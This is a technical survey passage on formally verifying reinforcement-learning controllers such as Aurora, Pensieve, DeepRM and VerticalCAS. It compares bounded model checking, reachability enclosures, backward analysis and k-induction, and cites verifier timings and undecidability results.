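The checks found no violation up to $k = 10$ of the requirement that Aurora eventually change its rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a state counts as stuck only if the output is exactly 0. Aurora multiplies or divides its rate by a factor that depends on the output, so an output of 0.0001 counts as a change even though it barely affects the rate.

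The two requirements for heavy loss are more informative because they use the same definition of a bad state, which is heavy loss with an output that is not negative. A single bad state violates the first requirement, and whiRL found one in which the loss is high and fluctuating and the network keeps its sending rate. The second requirement is violated only if bad states repeat forever, and whiRL found no such loop up to $k = 8$. So Aurora can fail to react at a given moment, but no pattern of losses that repeats after at most seven steps can make it fail indefinitely. Checking single decisions would have found the failure but could not have ruled out these loops.

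That answer took far more computation than the others. The queries took seconds up to $k = 3$, minutes from 4 to 6, and hours at 7 and 8, and they reached the 24-hour limit at 9 and 10. The number of network copies can't fully explain this, since the first requirement took only seconds with ten copies. The width of the input ranges probably matters more. In excellent conditions, ten of the 30 inputs are fixed and the others can vary by at most 0.02, so most ReLUs are always on or always off. Under heavy loss, the sending ratios can take any value from 2 upwards, so many more ReLUs can be either on or off.

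Amir and colleagues later reported proofs for runs of any length, including one that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. This contradicts the counterexample at $k = 2$, so the two results can't both be about the same network and the same requirement. Their talk slides list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" separately, and the proof may be for the weaker requirement. The networks may also differ. Aurora originally had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, according to *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024), while Amir and colleagues describe a single layer of 48.

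### Pensieve: stuck at the lowest resolution

Pensieve downloads a video in four-second segments. In the initial states, it has downloaded one segment at the second-lowest resolution, and the rest of its history is zero. The bounded liveness queries cover short videos from start to finish.

The first requirement is that Pensieve should choose a resolution above the lowest at least once during a video if every download takes less than four seconds and the player always has at least four seconds of video in reserve. For every $k$ from 2 to 8, whiRL found a video of $4(k+1)$ seconds in which Pensieve never does so. In the longest, which lasts 36 seconds, every segment after the first has the lowest resolution.

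These runs could be spurious because the published transition relation has no rule for how the amount of buffered video changes. The relation shifts the histories, reduces the segment count, and ties the last resolution and segment size to the network's choice. But it allows any amount of buffered video from four seconds up, even though the amount should grow whenever a segment downloads faster than it plays. The paper does not describe replaying the runs in a video player.

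In the opposite case every download takes longer than four seconds, and the reserve stays at one segment. whiRL found no video of up to 36 seconds in which Pensieve keeps choosing higher resolutions. Eliyahu and colleagues conclude that the requirement holds for these values of $k$. That conclusion is too strong if each query fixed either the download times or the throughputs, because the UNSAT answers would then cover only the values checked. Amir and colleagues later wrote that this requirement "could neither be proved nor disproved" with the tools of the time.

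Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward explains the difference. Pensieve's training penalises interruptions heavily, so it learned to be cautious on slow connections but had less reason to use fast ones well. They found some support for this when they ran the same checks during training. Aurora's finished network met two of its four requirements. It already met those two after the first of seven training episodes, and it failed the other two throughout. Pensieve's results also settled early in training. If this pattern holds generally, a designer who sees a failed check should change the reward before training for longer.

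### DeepRM: a bias towards job number 2

DeepRM's input is an image of the cluster's schedule and the waiting jobs, with more than 2,400 pixels. Each of DeepRM's four requirements concerns one decision, so $k = 1$ is enough, with no unrolling. A small job needs one of the ten units of processor and memory for one time step, while a large job needs all of them for 20 time steps.

Three requirements failed and one held, but the paper is inconsistent about which one held. It states that whiRL verified the first, which is about five small jobs on a half-empty cluster, but the description that follows is of the second, which is about one large job on an empty cluster.

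The number is probably right, but the description is probably wrong. Amir and colleagues later proved that when the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM always scores job number 2 above waiting, however busy the cluster is. DeepRM therefore never waits when the queue holds five small jobs, so the first requirement holds. It also never waits when the queue holds five identical jobs and the cluster is full, so the last two requirements fail in every such case, not just in rare ones.

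### Comparing two copies of the same controller

All ten requirements specify what the controller should do in a particular kind of situation. For most situations nobody knows the right action, which is why designers use reinforcement learning. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* by comparing two decisions of the same network. For example, if the measured throughput rises and everything else stays the same, Pensieve shouldn't choose a much lower resolution. Checking this doesn't require knowing which resolution is best.

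For a controller $\pi$, their requirements have the form

$$\forall x \in X,\; l_i \le s_i \le u_i: \quad f\big(\pi(x), \pi(x+s)\big) \le d$$

Here $X$ is a range of inputs, $s$ is a small change to them, $f$ measures how far the two actions differ, and $d$ is the tolerance. A monotonicity requirement limits how far the action may move the wrong way when selected inputs change in one direction. A robustness requirement limits how far the action may move in either direction when every input can change by up to $\varepsilon$.

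Their tool, diffRL, places two copies of the network side by side, as whiRL does for $k = 2$. The second copy receives a slightly altered version of the first copy's input state, whereas in whiRL it receives a possible next state.

For a controller with discrete actions, diffRL lists every forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six resolutions, and a drop of three or more levels counts as a violation, which gives six pairs, such as the highest resolution in the first copy and the lowest in the second. For each pair, diffRL generates a query that requires the first action to be chosen in one copy and the second in the other. If all six queries return UNSAT, the requirement holds. With 30 actions and a tolerance of 16 steps, there are 105 pairs, or 210 if changes in both directions count.

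Some violations are drastic. CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users, went from allocating 3 of 30 units of capacity to allocating 29 when its inputs changed by 0.001. This happened when the mobile network was nearly idle, a case that may have been rare in training.

diffRL checks a nine-input version of Aurora for small changes that turn a clear increase in the rate into a clear decrease. All three of its requirements hold if each input stays within the middle 70% of its range, and all three fail on the full ranges. The verified region is only about 4% of the input space by volume, since $0.7^9 \approx 0.04$.

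Training also had a less consistent effect here than in the whiRL study. Pensieve violated the throughput requirement less often as training progressed, but some queries that diffRL had proved safe at one stage became unsafe later.

### Did earlier work check only single points?

Zangooei and colleagues argue that whiRL, Dethise and colleagues' work and similar tools can check only "point properties", in which the state and the expected action are "fixed to concrete constants".

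The criticism is wrong for Aurora. The heavy-loss requirements let all 30 inputs vary, ten of them without a stated upper limit, and the expected action is any negative number. The requirements for excellent conditions still let 20 inputs vary, though within very narrow ranges. The criticism is closer to the truth for Pensieve, since each query fixed the download times or the throughputs and most of the initial history was zero. It is largely right for DeepRM, where the requirements specify the exact load and jobs.

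Dethise and colleagues started from fixed points in most of their experiments. In one ordinary situation, an attacker had to shift Pensieve's inputs by 8.1% of their ranges to change its decision. In another, where Pensieve's decision was close, 4.2% was enough. But they also left groups of inputs free. They proved that in both situations the sizes of the next segments could take any value without affecting the decision, and their result about 1,200 kilobits per second fixes only four of 25 inputs.

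diffRL adds wider coverage and requirements that need no reference action, but each requirement concerns a single decision. Zangooei and colleagues correctly point out that a proof over a range of inputs applies however the system reached them, but some failures only exist over several steps. A video player that always chose the lowest resolution would satisfy all three of diffRL's requirements for Pensieve, because its choice never changes, but it would fail whiRL's first requirement at every horizon. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a constant output can pass diffRL's requirements.

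The wider field has also focused on requirements that don't involve time. For example, the 2026 verification competition includes five learned video-resolution networks, whose specifications Ladner and colleagues describe as bounds on the prediction error and monotonicity.

### Three verifiers on the same queries

Because diffRL's queries are in a general form, Zangooei and colleagues could run the same queries on Marabou, Gurobi and alpha-beta-CROWN, with a limit of ten minutes per query. The parameter counts below for CMARS and Aurora are calculated from the layer sizes they report.

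| Network | Parameters | Marabou | Gurobi | Alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMARS, two hidden layers | 2,200–2,700 | Some timeouts | Decides every query | Some timeouts |
| CMARS, three hidden layers, 30 actions | 3,700 | Fewer proofs than Gurobi | Some timeouts | Finishes every query |
| Aurora, 70% of each range | 34,400 | Proves all three | Proves all three | Proves all three |
| Aurora, full ranges | 34,400 | Timeouts | Finds all three violations | Timeouts |
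| Pensieve, two sizes | 27,100 and 103,200 | Cannot run it | Some timeouts | Some timeouts |

Gurobi did best on the smallest networks but began to time out when CMARS had three layers. On the three-layer version with 15 actions, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. Alpha-beta-CROWN tended to prove more queries safe than Marabou but found fewer violations. It might have done better on a graphics processor, which it is designed for, but the paper mentions only a CPU.

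Marabou could not check this version of Pensieve because the network splits its input into six groups and processes each separately, an operation Marabou doesn't support. In 2021, whiRL used Marabou on a version of Pensieve, so the obstacle is how this network is built rather than its task.

For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the queries that got an answer got it from only one of the two remaining verifiers. For the smaller network, the share was about 35%. A user who relies on one verifier may therefore conclude that a query is too hard when another verifier would answer it within minutes.

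The two Pensieve networks earned nearly identical rewards during training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer queries undecided. A designer who intends to verify a controller can therefore benefit a lot from training a smaller one first. The share of undecided queries also varied between training stages of the same network, even though the inputs and number of neurons stayed the same. Later stages were often harder to verify, which Zangooei and colleagues attribute to the network learning more complicated boundaries between actions as it improves.

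## Longer horizons: one large query or one query per step

A smaller network saves even more work in a multi-step query, because unrolling multiplies the network's size. If the network has $n$ ReLUs, $k$ copies have $kn$ ReLUs and up to $2^{kn}$ cases. Each extra step multiplies the maximum number of cases by $2^n$, which is about a million for a network with 20 ReLUs. whiRL's heavy-loss queries for Aurora, for example, took seconds with three copies and hours with eight.

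Bounds normally rule out most of these combinations, but they are less effective in later copies. The user gives the range of the first state, but the solver computes the range of every later one, and the computed range is usually a little too wide. Suppose a ReLU's input can lie between $-r$ and $r$. The triangle that replaces the ReLU then allows an output of up to $r/2$ at input 0, where the true output is 0. This error widens the range of the next state, which makes $r$ larger in the next copy. Wider ranges also leave more ReLUs undecided, so the copies furthest from the initial state tend to have the loosest bounds and need the most splits.

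### Environments that branch

The environment can also multiply the cases. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which a ReLU network acts on a piecewise-linear environment with at most $b$ possible responses to each action.

Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system eventually reaches a given kind of state, even if the environment is deterministic. The proof uses a system that simulates an arbitrary program and stores the program's memory in the digits of two real numbers. An algorithm that could always decide whether this system reaches such a state could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

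With a limit of $k$ steps, the problem becomes decidable, and its difficulty depends on the property. Bounded safety is coNP-complete, as is proving a property of a single network call. A violation consists of one initial state and one path of $k$ steps, which a computer can check quickly. A single run can't refute the requirement that the environment always has some sequence of responses that leads to the goal, since a counterexample is an initial state from which all $b^k$ paths fail. For properties that mix "on every path" and "on some path", the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The best known upper bound is coNEXPTIME, which allows for counterexamples of exponential size.

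Akintunde and colleagues' tool, VenMAS, can check bounded safety in two ways. The first uses a single mixed-integer program in which extra 0–1 variables select the environment's response at each step. The second creates a separate, smaller program for each path and queues these programs for eight worker processes, stopping as soon as one finds a violation. VenMAS doesn't queue a path if simple bounds already show that it can't end in a bad state.

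They tested both on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that tells a pilot once per second whether to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous instruction, and each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The pilot can respond with one of three accelerations, so ten steps allow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the property requires a vertical distance of more than 100 feet after $k$ steps. These are the times for $k = 10$, with a limit of one hour:

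| Initial vertical speed (ft/s) | One query | One query per path, one worker | One query per path, eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 0.5 s | 170 s | 172 s |
| −37.5 | 2.7 s | 179 s | 181 s |
| −39.0 | 68 s | 987 s | 563 s |
| −39.5 | 1,302 s | 1,855 s | 1,109 s |
| −40.0 | 1,761 s | 3,184 s | 2,167 s |
| −40.5 | 1,552 s | timeout | 3,435 s |
| −43.5 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

The single query was usually faster because its bounds stayed tight over all ten steps. Using one query per step needed almost three minutes just to generate the paths and discard them. The slow cases probably lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe starting positions, where bounds alone can't show whether a position is safe. Eight workers were faster than one on these cases, but less than twice as fast.

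A "safe" answer also doesn't rule out every collision, because the model allows fewer accelerations than the real pilot can choose. After some instructions, the pilot may choose any acceleration in an interval, such as $g/4$ to $g/3$, but the model includes only three values from it. The check would miss a collision that requires a value in between.

The result was the opposite for FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. At $k = 8$, the single query took 3,476 seconds to prove safety and the separate queries took 10. The agent starts on one known tile, so the separate queries can use its exact position at each step of a given path. The single query has to use bounds that include all three tiles where the agent might slip, and these bounds soon become too loose to be useful. FrozenLake is an unusually favourable case for separate queries, though. This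 grid has only nine tiles, so one could also run the network nine times and trace every path by hand.

### Enclosing one step at a time

Another way to reach longer horizons is to use a separate query for each step. The verifier computes a simple set, usually a box that gives a range for each variable, containing every state the system can reach after one step. That box becomes the set of initial states for the next query. If no box overlaps the bad states, the system is safe for all the steps computed. Each query contains only one copy of the network, so the total time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

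The boxes contain the true reachable sets, but they may be much larger. Take the water tank from the earlier example, with $x' = x + 0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ and a limit of 0.85. Suppose the level is currently between 0.6 and 0.8. A simple tool first bounds the network's output, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and then combines the two ranges as if they were independent:

$$0.6 + 0.3 - 0.6 = 0.3 \;\le\; x' \;\le\; 0.8 + 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.9$$

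The upper bound exceeds 0.85, so the tool can't prove safety. This is a false alarm, because $x'$ equals $1.3 - x$ in this range and is therefore at most 0.7.

If the tool continues from this box, the error grows quickly. The second column of enclosures below shows what happens if it first cuts each box into pieces 0.1 wide and treats them separately:

| Step | True range | One box | Pieces 0.1 wide |
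|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1.3 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

Splitting the first box at 0.7 gives 0.5 to 0.8 for the lower half and 0.4 to 0.7 for the upper half. Together they cover 0.4 to 0.8, which removes the false alarm. The false alarm returns one step later because the enclosure now includes levels between 0.5 and 0.6, where a piece of the same width gives an upper bound of 0.9. A piece of width $w$ gives an upper bound of at most $0.8 + w$, so pieces narrower than 0.05 are enough to prove safety at every step. Ten pieces of width 0.04 cover the range from 0.4 to 0.8, but with six state variables, ten pieces per variable would make a million boxes.

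### Keeping state and action together

A better calculation avoids most of this splitting. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) point out that a method that bounds the actions first has to assume that the controller could take its most extreme actions in every state. They instead use linear bounds on the network's output, as Marabou does, and compute the most extreme next state that these bounds allow. In the tank, both bounds are $2x - 1$ for levels between 0.6 and 0.8, so this gives the exact range, 0.5 to 0.7, without a split.

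This was faster than the leading method of the time, though less tight for a single set. Everett and colleagues used part of the time they saved to split the initial set, and the combination was five times less conservative and took 150 times less computation time. They also applied it to a system with 270 state variables. Their basic formulation handles linear plants, and an extension handles polynomial ones.

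Using one query per step can introduce error even if each step is calculated perfectly. Suppose two state variables always add up to 1. The true reachable set is then a line segment, but the smallest box around it is a square, so the next query starts from many states that the system can't be in. A single query over several steps avoids this because it keeps the equations that connect each state to the first one.

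### Whole runs against short ones

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, tried both approaches on two standard control problems. In the first, a car with a weak engine must roll back and forth to reach the top of a hill. The second is the cart-pole. Their "one-shot" method puts the whole run into one query, while their recursive method encloses the reachable states in a rectangle after every one or two steps. The solver combined Z3 with Gurobi.

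Even when the car's network had a single hidden neuron, the one-shot method took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for any horizon above 38 steps. Thirty-eight copies of this network have fewer neurons than one copy of Aurora, so the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. The plant's equations and the choice among three actions also add difficulty at every step. On the cart-pole, the one-shot method failed beyond ten steps for every controller.

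The recursive runs covered 200 steps for the car and 25 for the cart-pole. They used larger networks, such as one with two hidden layers of 32 neurons for the car, so the times aren't directly comparable. These networks are harder to verify, which makes the difference in horizon more notable.

The study's main idea was to convert the network into an equivalent decision tree before verification. In its worked example, a network with one hidden neuron computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ from the car's velocity $v$ and gives the actions left, idle and right the scores 0.001, 0 and $z$. It therefore pushes right if $v > 0.001$ and left otherwise. A tree can express this rule without $z$. For the one-neuron controller, the tree raised the one-shot limit from 38 steps to 64. In the recursive runs, trees made verification up to 21 times faster for the car but only twice as fast for the cart-pole. The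 upper bound on a tree's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the cart-pole has four inputs while the car has two.

### Controllers that use a camera

When a controller takes camera images as input, nobody can write down which images are possible in a given state. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) builds on a workaround that Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced in 2022. A second network, trained on real images, generates an image from the system's state and a few extra numbers for lighting, weather and other surroundings. This generator feeds its image to the controller, so the two form one network from state to action. A proof then covers the images the generator can produce, which may differ from those of a real camera.

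The 2022 method divides the state space into a grid of cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the controller's output, and the tool then computes a range for the next state and marks every cell that range touches. This introduces one error by treating state and action as independent, as in the tank, and another by rounding the range up to whole cells. Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by including the plant in the verified function, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. They reduce the second by unrolling two or three steps before rounding.

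The first test used an aircraft that steers along the centre of a taxiway. The grid has 128 × 128 cells for the aircraft's sideways position and heading.

| | 2022 method | Plant included, one step | Plant included, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after one step | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells still reachable once the set stops changing | 661 | 383 | 240 |
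| Computing time, all machines together | not given | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

The two-step version left the smallest set but took 77 times as long as the one-step version. Cai and colleagues had first tried alpha-beta-CROWN, which failed because its initial bounds on the steering angle extended past 90°, where the tangent in the plant's equation becomes infinite. They used an exact method instead, and the second copy of the network apparently made it much slower.

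The second test was an emergency braking system with a grid of 100 × 100 cells for distance and speed. In simulations, the car hit the obstacle from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. The one-step method could not prove any of the others safe, even those where the car was far away and barely moving. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance, and the slowest cells cover speeds up to 0.3 metres per second. A car in one of the slowest cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a control period of 0.05 seconds, but if it crosses into the next cell, the tool marks that whole cell as reachable. The modelled car can therefore advance 0.6 metres in every period, as if it were travelling at 12 metres per second.

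Unrolling reduced the problem, and so did a slower controller:

| Control frequency | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

At 5 Hz the controller brakes slightly worse, and the number of unsafe cells rises by 4.4%. But the car moves further between decisions, so the tool rounds less often over the same distance, and almost no cells are left undecided. An engineer who can tolerate the small loss in performance may prefer the slower controller because its safety is much easier to prove.

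Cai and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to compute bounds for the braking system. At 10 Hz, the three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours, only three times as long as the one-step analysis. A version with 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers took 3,609 GPU-hours and left about 780 cells undecided.

These networks are far larger than Aurora or Pensieve, but the proofs cover very little visual variety. The generator's four extra inputs follow a standard normal distribution in training, while verification lets each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. Fewer than one in 200 million random draws would put all four inputs in that range, so the proofs cover roughly one image per distance, with slight variations.

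### Working from both ends

Every method so far works forwards from the initial states. One can also work backwards from the bad states, computing which states could lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions. Its tool computes forward sets for most of the run and backward sets for the last few steps. The system is safe if no forward set intersects the bad states and the last forward set intersects none of the backward sets.

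A backward step is harder than a forward one. The solver looks for the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the system could enter the target set. At first, the earlier state could be anywhere in the operating range, and the bounds on a nonlinear plant are very loose over such a wide range. The values the solver finds form a box, which the tool uses as the new operating range to recompute the bounds and solve again. On a model of an aircraft's attitude, repeating this made the final box about 200 times smaller. Because backward steps take more computation, FABRIC uses them for at most a quarter of the run.

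The forward part combines several steps per query. For a simplified car with 50 steps, the tool computes forwards in four groups of ten steps and one of seven, then computes the remaining three backwards. The car's largest controller has 1,000 hidden neurons, so a query for ten steps contains 10,000 hidden neurons, whereas a query for the whole run would contain 50,000.

The table below shows the comparison with forward analysis alone, using the largest controller for each system. The last two columns cover separate requirements, avoiding the bad states and reaching a goal.

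| System | State variables | Steps | Hidden neurons | Forward only, both requirements | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven cart | 4 | 20 | 3 × 200 | 3 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 50 | 1,000 | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 3 × 128 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

For the cart, forward analysis is so quick that backward steps only add time. For the car, FABRIC checks both requirements in 793 seconds, 3.7 times faster than forward analysis. For the aircraft, FABRIC is faster than forward analysis at checking only whether the system avoids the bad states, but takes about twice as long to check both requirements.

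Judging by these numbers, it was feasible in 2026 to handle nonlinear plants with four to six state variables over ten to 50 steps, using networks of several hundred to a thousand neurons. Neither the number of steps nor the number of neurons predicts the time well. The aircraft takes longest of the three, although it has the shortest run and the smallest network. It has more state variables, and its equations contain many products of them. The initial sets also matter. The car's 50-step result covers a very small range of starting states, since its initial box is only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in direction and speed.

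### Choosing how much to unroll

A single query suits error finding because a SAT result gives the user a complete run to replay. A box that overlaps the bad states gives no such run, and the system may be unable to reach any state in the overlap. A single query also works well for proofs if the bounds stay tight over the whole run, as they did for most of the VerticalCAS cases.

Enclosing each step separately is often the only computationally feasible way to prove safety over dozens or hundreds of steps. It works best when the controller brings different states closer together, because the shrinking of the true set can then compensate for the errors in the boxes. The user can also split the boxes into small pieces when there are only two or three state variables. Splitting takes too much computation when there are many variables, and linear bounds that relate the action to the state are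 then more useful.

If the enclosures grow too fast, combining a few steps in each query usually helps. The braking system suggests that this is worthwhile when the state moves much less in one step than the width of a box, because most of the error then comes from the enclosures, and using fewer of them will give a better result.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) offers finer control over the same trade-off. Its method represents the reachable set exactly, without unrolling the network, but each undecided ReLU still adds a variable with two possible values, so the description grows with every step. The user can limit the number of these variables. The tool then ranks the undecided ReLUs by the area of their triangles, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}|l|u$ for an input between $l$ and $u$, and loosens as many as necessary to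 stay within the limit. For networks that are too large for exact analysis, the toolbox NNV3 (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) can sample the network's behaviour and give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

The two approaches can also be combined. FABRIC's backward analysis can first compute a box for each step, then use these boxes as bounds in a query that covers several steps at once. The boxes may be too loose to prove safety by themselves, but they bound the later copies of the network, where bounds help a large query most.

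## Proving safety for all time: induction and invariants

An UNSAT answer at horizon $k$ does not show that the next state is safe, and neither does a long series of such answers. For example, a system might have one state variable that starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 per step, where a state is bad if the variable reaches 1. Every query up to $k = 100$ returns UNSAT, with no sign that the query at $k = 101$ will return SAT.

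If a system has finitely many states, a long enough search that finds no bad state proves safety, because the shortest run to a bad state never visits a state twice. The counter modulo 4 needs only $k = 4$. Neural controllers take real numbers as inputs, so in theory they have no such limit. Computers store these numbers with finite precision, but 30 inputs of 32 bits each have up to $2^{960}$ combinations, so the limit is too large to be useful in practice.

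### Why no algorithm settles every case

Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it ever reaches a given set of states. Akintunde and colleagues had already proved a similar result for piecewise-linear plants. In the newer proof, the plant simply takes the controller's output as the next state, $x' = N(x)$, so simplifying the plant doesn't make the general problem decidable.

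The proof turns a two-counter machine into a network. The machine has two counters, which hold non-negative integers, and a program of numbered lines. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is 0, jumps to another line if a counter is 0, or stops the machine. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it ever stops.

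The state of the control loop is $(p, c_0, c_1)$, where $p$ is the current line number and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the counters. The network has to carry out one instruction per step, so it first has to recognise the current line. Three ReLUs are enough to do this for line $\ell$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - \ell + 1), \qquad a_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $a_\ell$ is 1 if $p = \ell$ and 0 otherwise. If line $\ell$ adds 1 to the first counter, the network computes $c_0' = c_0 + a_\ell$ and $p' = p + a_\ell$. For a subtraction it computes $c_0' = \mathrm{ReLU}(c_0 - a_\ell)$ instead. A jump to line $m$ when $c_0 = 0$ takes one more ReLU:

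$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_\ell - c_0), \qquad p' = p + a_\ell + (m - \ell - 1)\,z$$

Here $z$ is 1 only if the machine is on line $\ell$ and the counter is empty. The full network has one such part for every line, and the output layer combines their results. All parts run at every step, but only the one for the current line changes anything. The loop reaches a state in which $p$ is the number of the stop line exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore decide whether any given machine stops, which no algorithm can do.

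In one example program, line 0 adds 1 to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is 0, and line 2 stops. The states are $(0,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(1,2,0)$ and so on. If line 2 is the bad state, every bounded query returns UNSAT. This program never stops because the second counter is always 0, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

The proof needs only a small network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and a single initial state. Schilling and Zimmermann also reduce the depth to one hidden layer by putting the original network's layers side by side and running the loop seven times per instruction. A marker moves through seven positions to show when an instruction is complete. In this version, the number of inputs grows with the size of the program.

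For some plants the question is still semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm always finds a run to a bad state if there is one, but may otherwise search forever. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for every plant that a finite automaton can describe by reading real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits. These include plants that switch between several linear modes, which can represent adaptive cruise control. The algorithm works much like bounded model checking, examining one step, then two, then three.

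A search that runs long enough will find a violation in every unsafe system of this kind, but any method for proving safety will fail on some safe systems.

### k-induction

A proof by k-induction consists of two queries. The first is the ordinary bounded query with $k$ states. The second looks for $k$ consecutive good states followed by a bad one:

$$\exists x_1, \dots, x_{k+1}.\;\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \neg B(x_i) \,\wedge\, B(x_{k+1})$$

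This formula doesn't contain $I$, so the sequence may start in any state. If both queries return UNSAT, the system is safe forever. If some run did reach a bad state, at least $k$ good states would come directly before the first bad one, because the bounded query rules out bad states in the first $k$ positions. Those $k$ states and the bad one would then satisfy the second query, contradicting its UNSAT result.

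The two-line argument that the water tank never reaches 0.85 was an induction with $k = 1$, because no step from any state ends above 0.8. A different requirement for the same tank needs $k = 2$. Measure the level from a mark on the wall, so that it can be negative, and call a state bad if $x < -0.5$. As before,

$$x' = x + 0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad x_1 \in [0, 0.2]$$

With $k = 1$, the second query returns SAT, for example at $x_1 = 2$. That level is good, but the controller drains 3 units, so the next level is $2 + 0.3 - 3 = -0.7$. Any level above 1.8 causes the same problem. The tank never gets that full, so this is not a real violation, but the query does not exclude such levels.

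With $k = 2$ there are three states, and the second one is the result of a step, so $x_2 \le 0.8$. Two cases remain:

- If $x_2 \le 0.5$, the drain is shut and $x_3 = x_2 + 0.3$. Since $x_2$ is good, it is at least $-0.5$, so $x_3 \ge -0.2$.
- If $0.5 < x_2 \le 0.8$, then $x_3 = 1.3 - x_2$, which is at least 0.5.

Neither case allows $x_3 < -0.5$, so the answer is UNSAT. The bounded query for two states is also UNSAT, because the first two levels lie in $[0, 0.2]$ and $[0.3, 0.5]$. Together, these results prove that the tank is safe for all time, using two copies of the network.

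The extra state helped because no level leads to level 2. In general, each increase in $k$ removes false alarms that depend on states without a long enough chain of predecessors, but requires another copy of the network.

For some safe systems, k-induction fails at every $k$. Suppose $x' = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the initial state is $x = 0$, and states with $x \ge 1$ are bad. The system is safe because the state stays at 0 forever. But any positive value doubles at each step, so a sequence that starts at $2^{-k}$ passes through $k$ good states and then reaches 1. The second query is therefore SAT for every $k$.

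### What whiRL 2.0 proved

The second version of whiRL, which Amir and colleagues released in 2021, runs both kinds of query in turn. At each $k$, it first searches for a violation from an initial state. If it finds none, it tries the inductive query. If that fails, it raises $k$ by one and repeats until the time limit.

For liveness the inductive query is shorter than the one that searches for cycles:

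$$\exists x_1, \dots, x_k.\;\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \neg G(x_i)$$

UNSAT means that any $k$ consecutive states include a good one, so $k$ is a deadline for reaching the next good state. This guarantee also covers infinite runs that never repeat a state, which a search for cycles can't detect.

Amir and colleagues returned to the three controllers that Eliyahu and colleagues had checked:

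| Controller | What they report proving | $k$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate (disputed, see below) | 2 | Seconds |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: don't choose the highest resolution | 1 | About 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | Five identical jobs: prefer job 2 to waiting | Single decision | Seconds |

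The first result is a clear advance. The earlier queries had found no loop of bad decisions up to $k = 8$ and had run out of time at $k = 9$. The proof at $k = 5$ covers loops of every length and says how long a failure can last: of any five consecutive decisions under heavy loss and low delay, Aurora lowers its rate in at least one. Asking for more made the problem easier here, because a proof at five states makes the much slower queries at seven and eight unnecessary. (The two studies used different computers, so their times are not directly comparable.)

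The Pensieve result is narrower than the paper's description, which is that Pensieve should reduce the resolution when downloads are slow. The formula in the appendix requires only that some other resolution score higher than the top one. A player that always chose the second-highest resolution would satisfy it, but would fail the 2021 requirement to choose the lowest resolution at some point. The formula also sets all past download times to the same value, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, and assumes that the last segment had the second-lowest resolution. As written, it does not cover connections whose speed varies, or the states after Pensieve has switched to another resolution.

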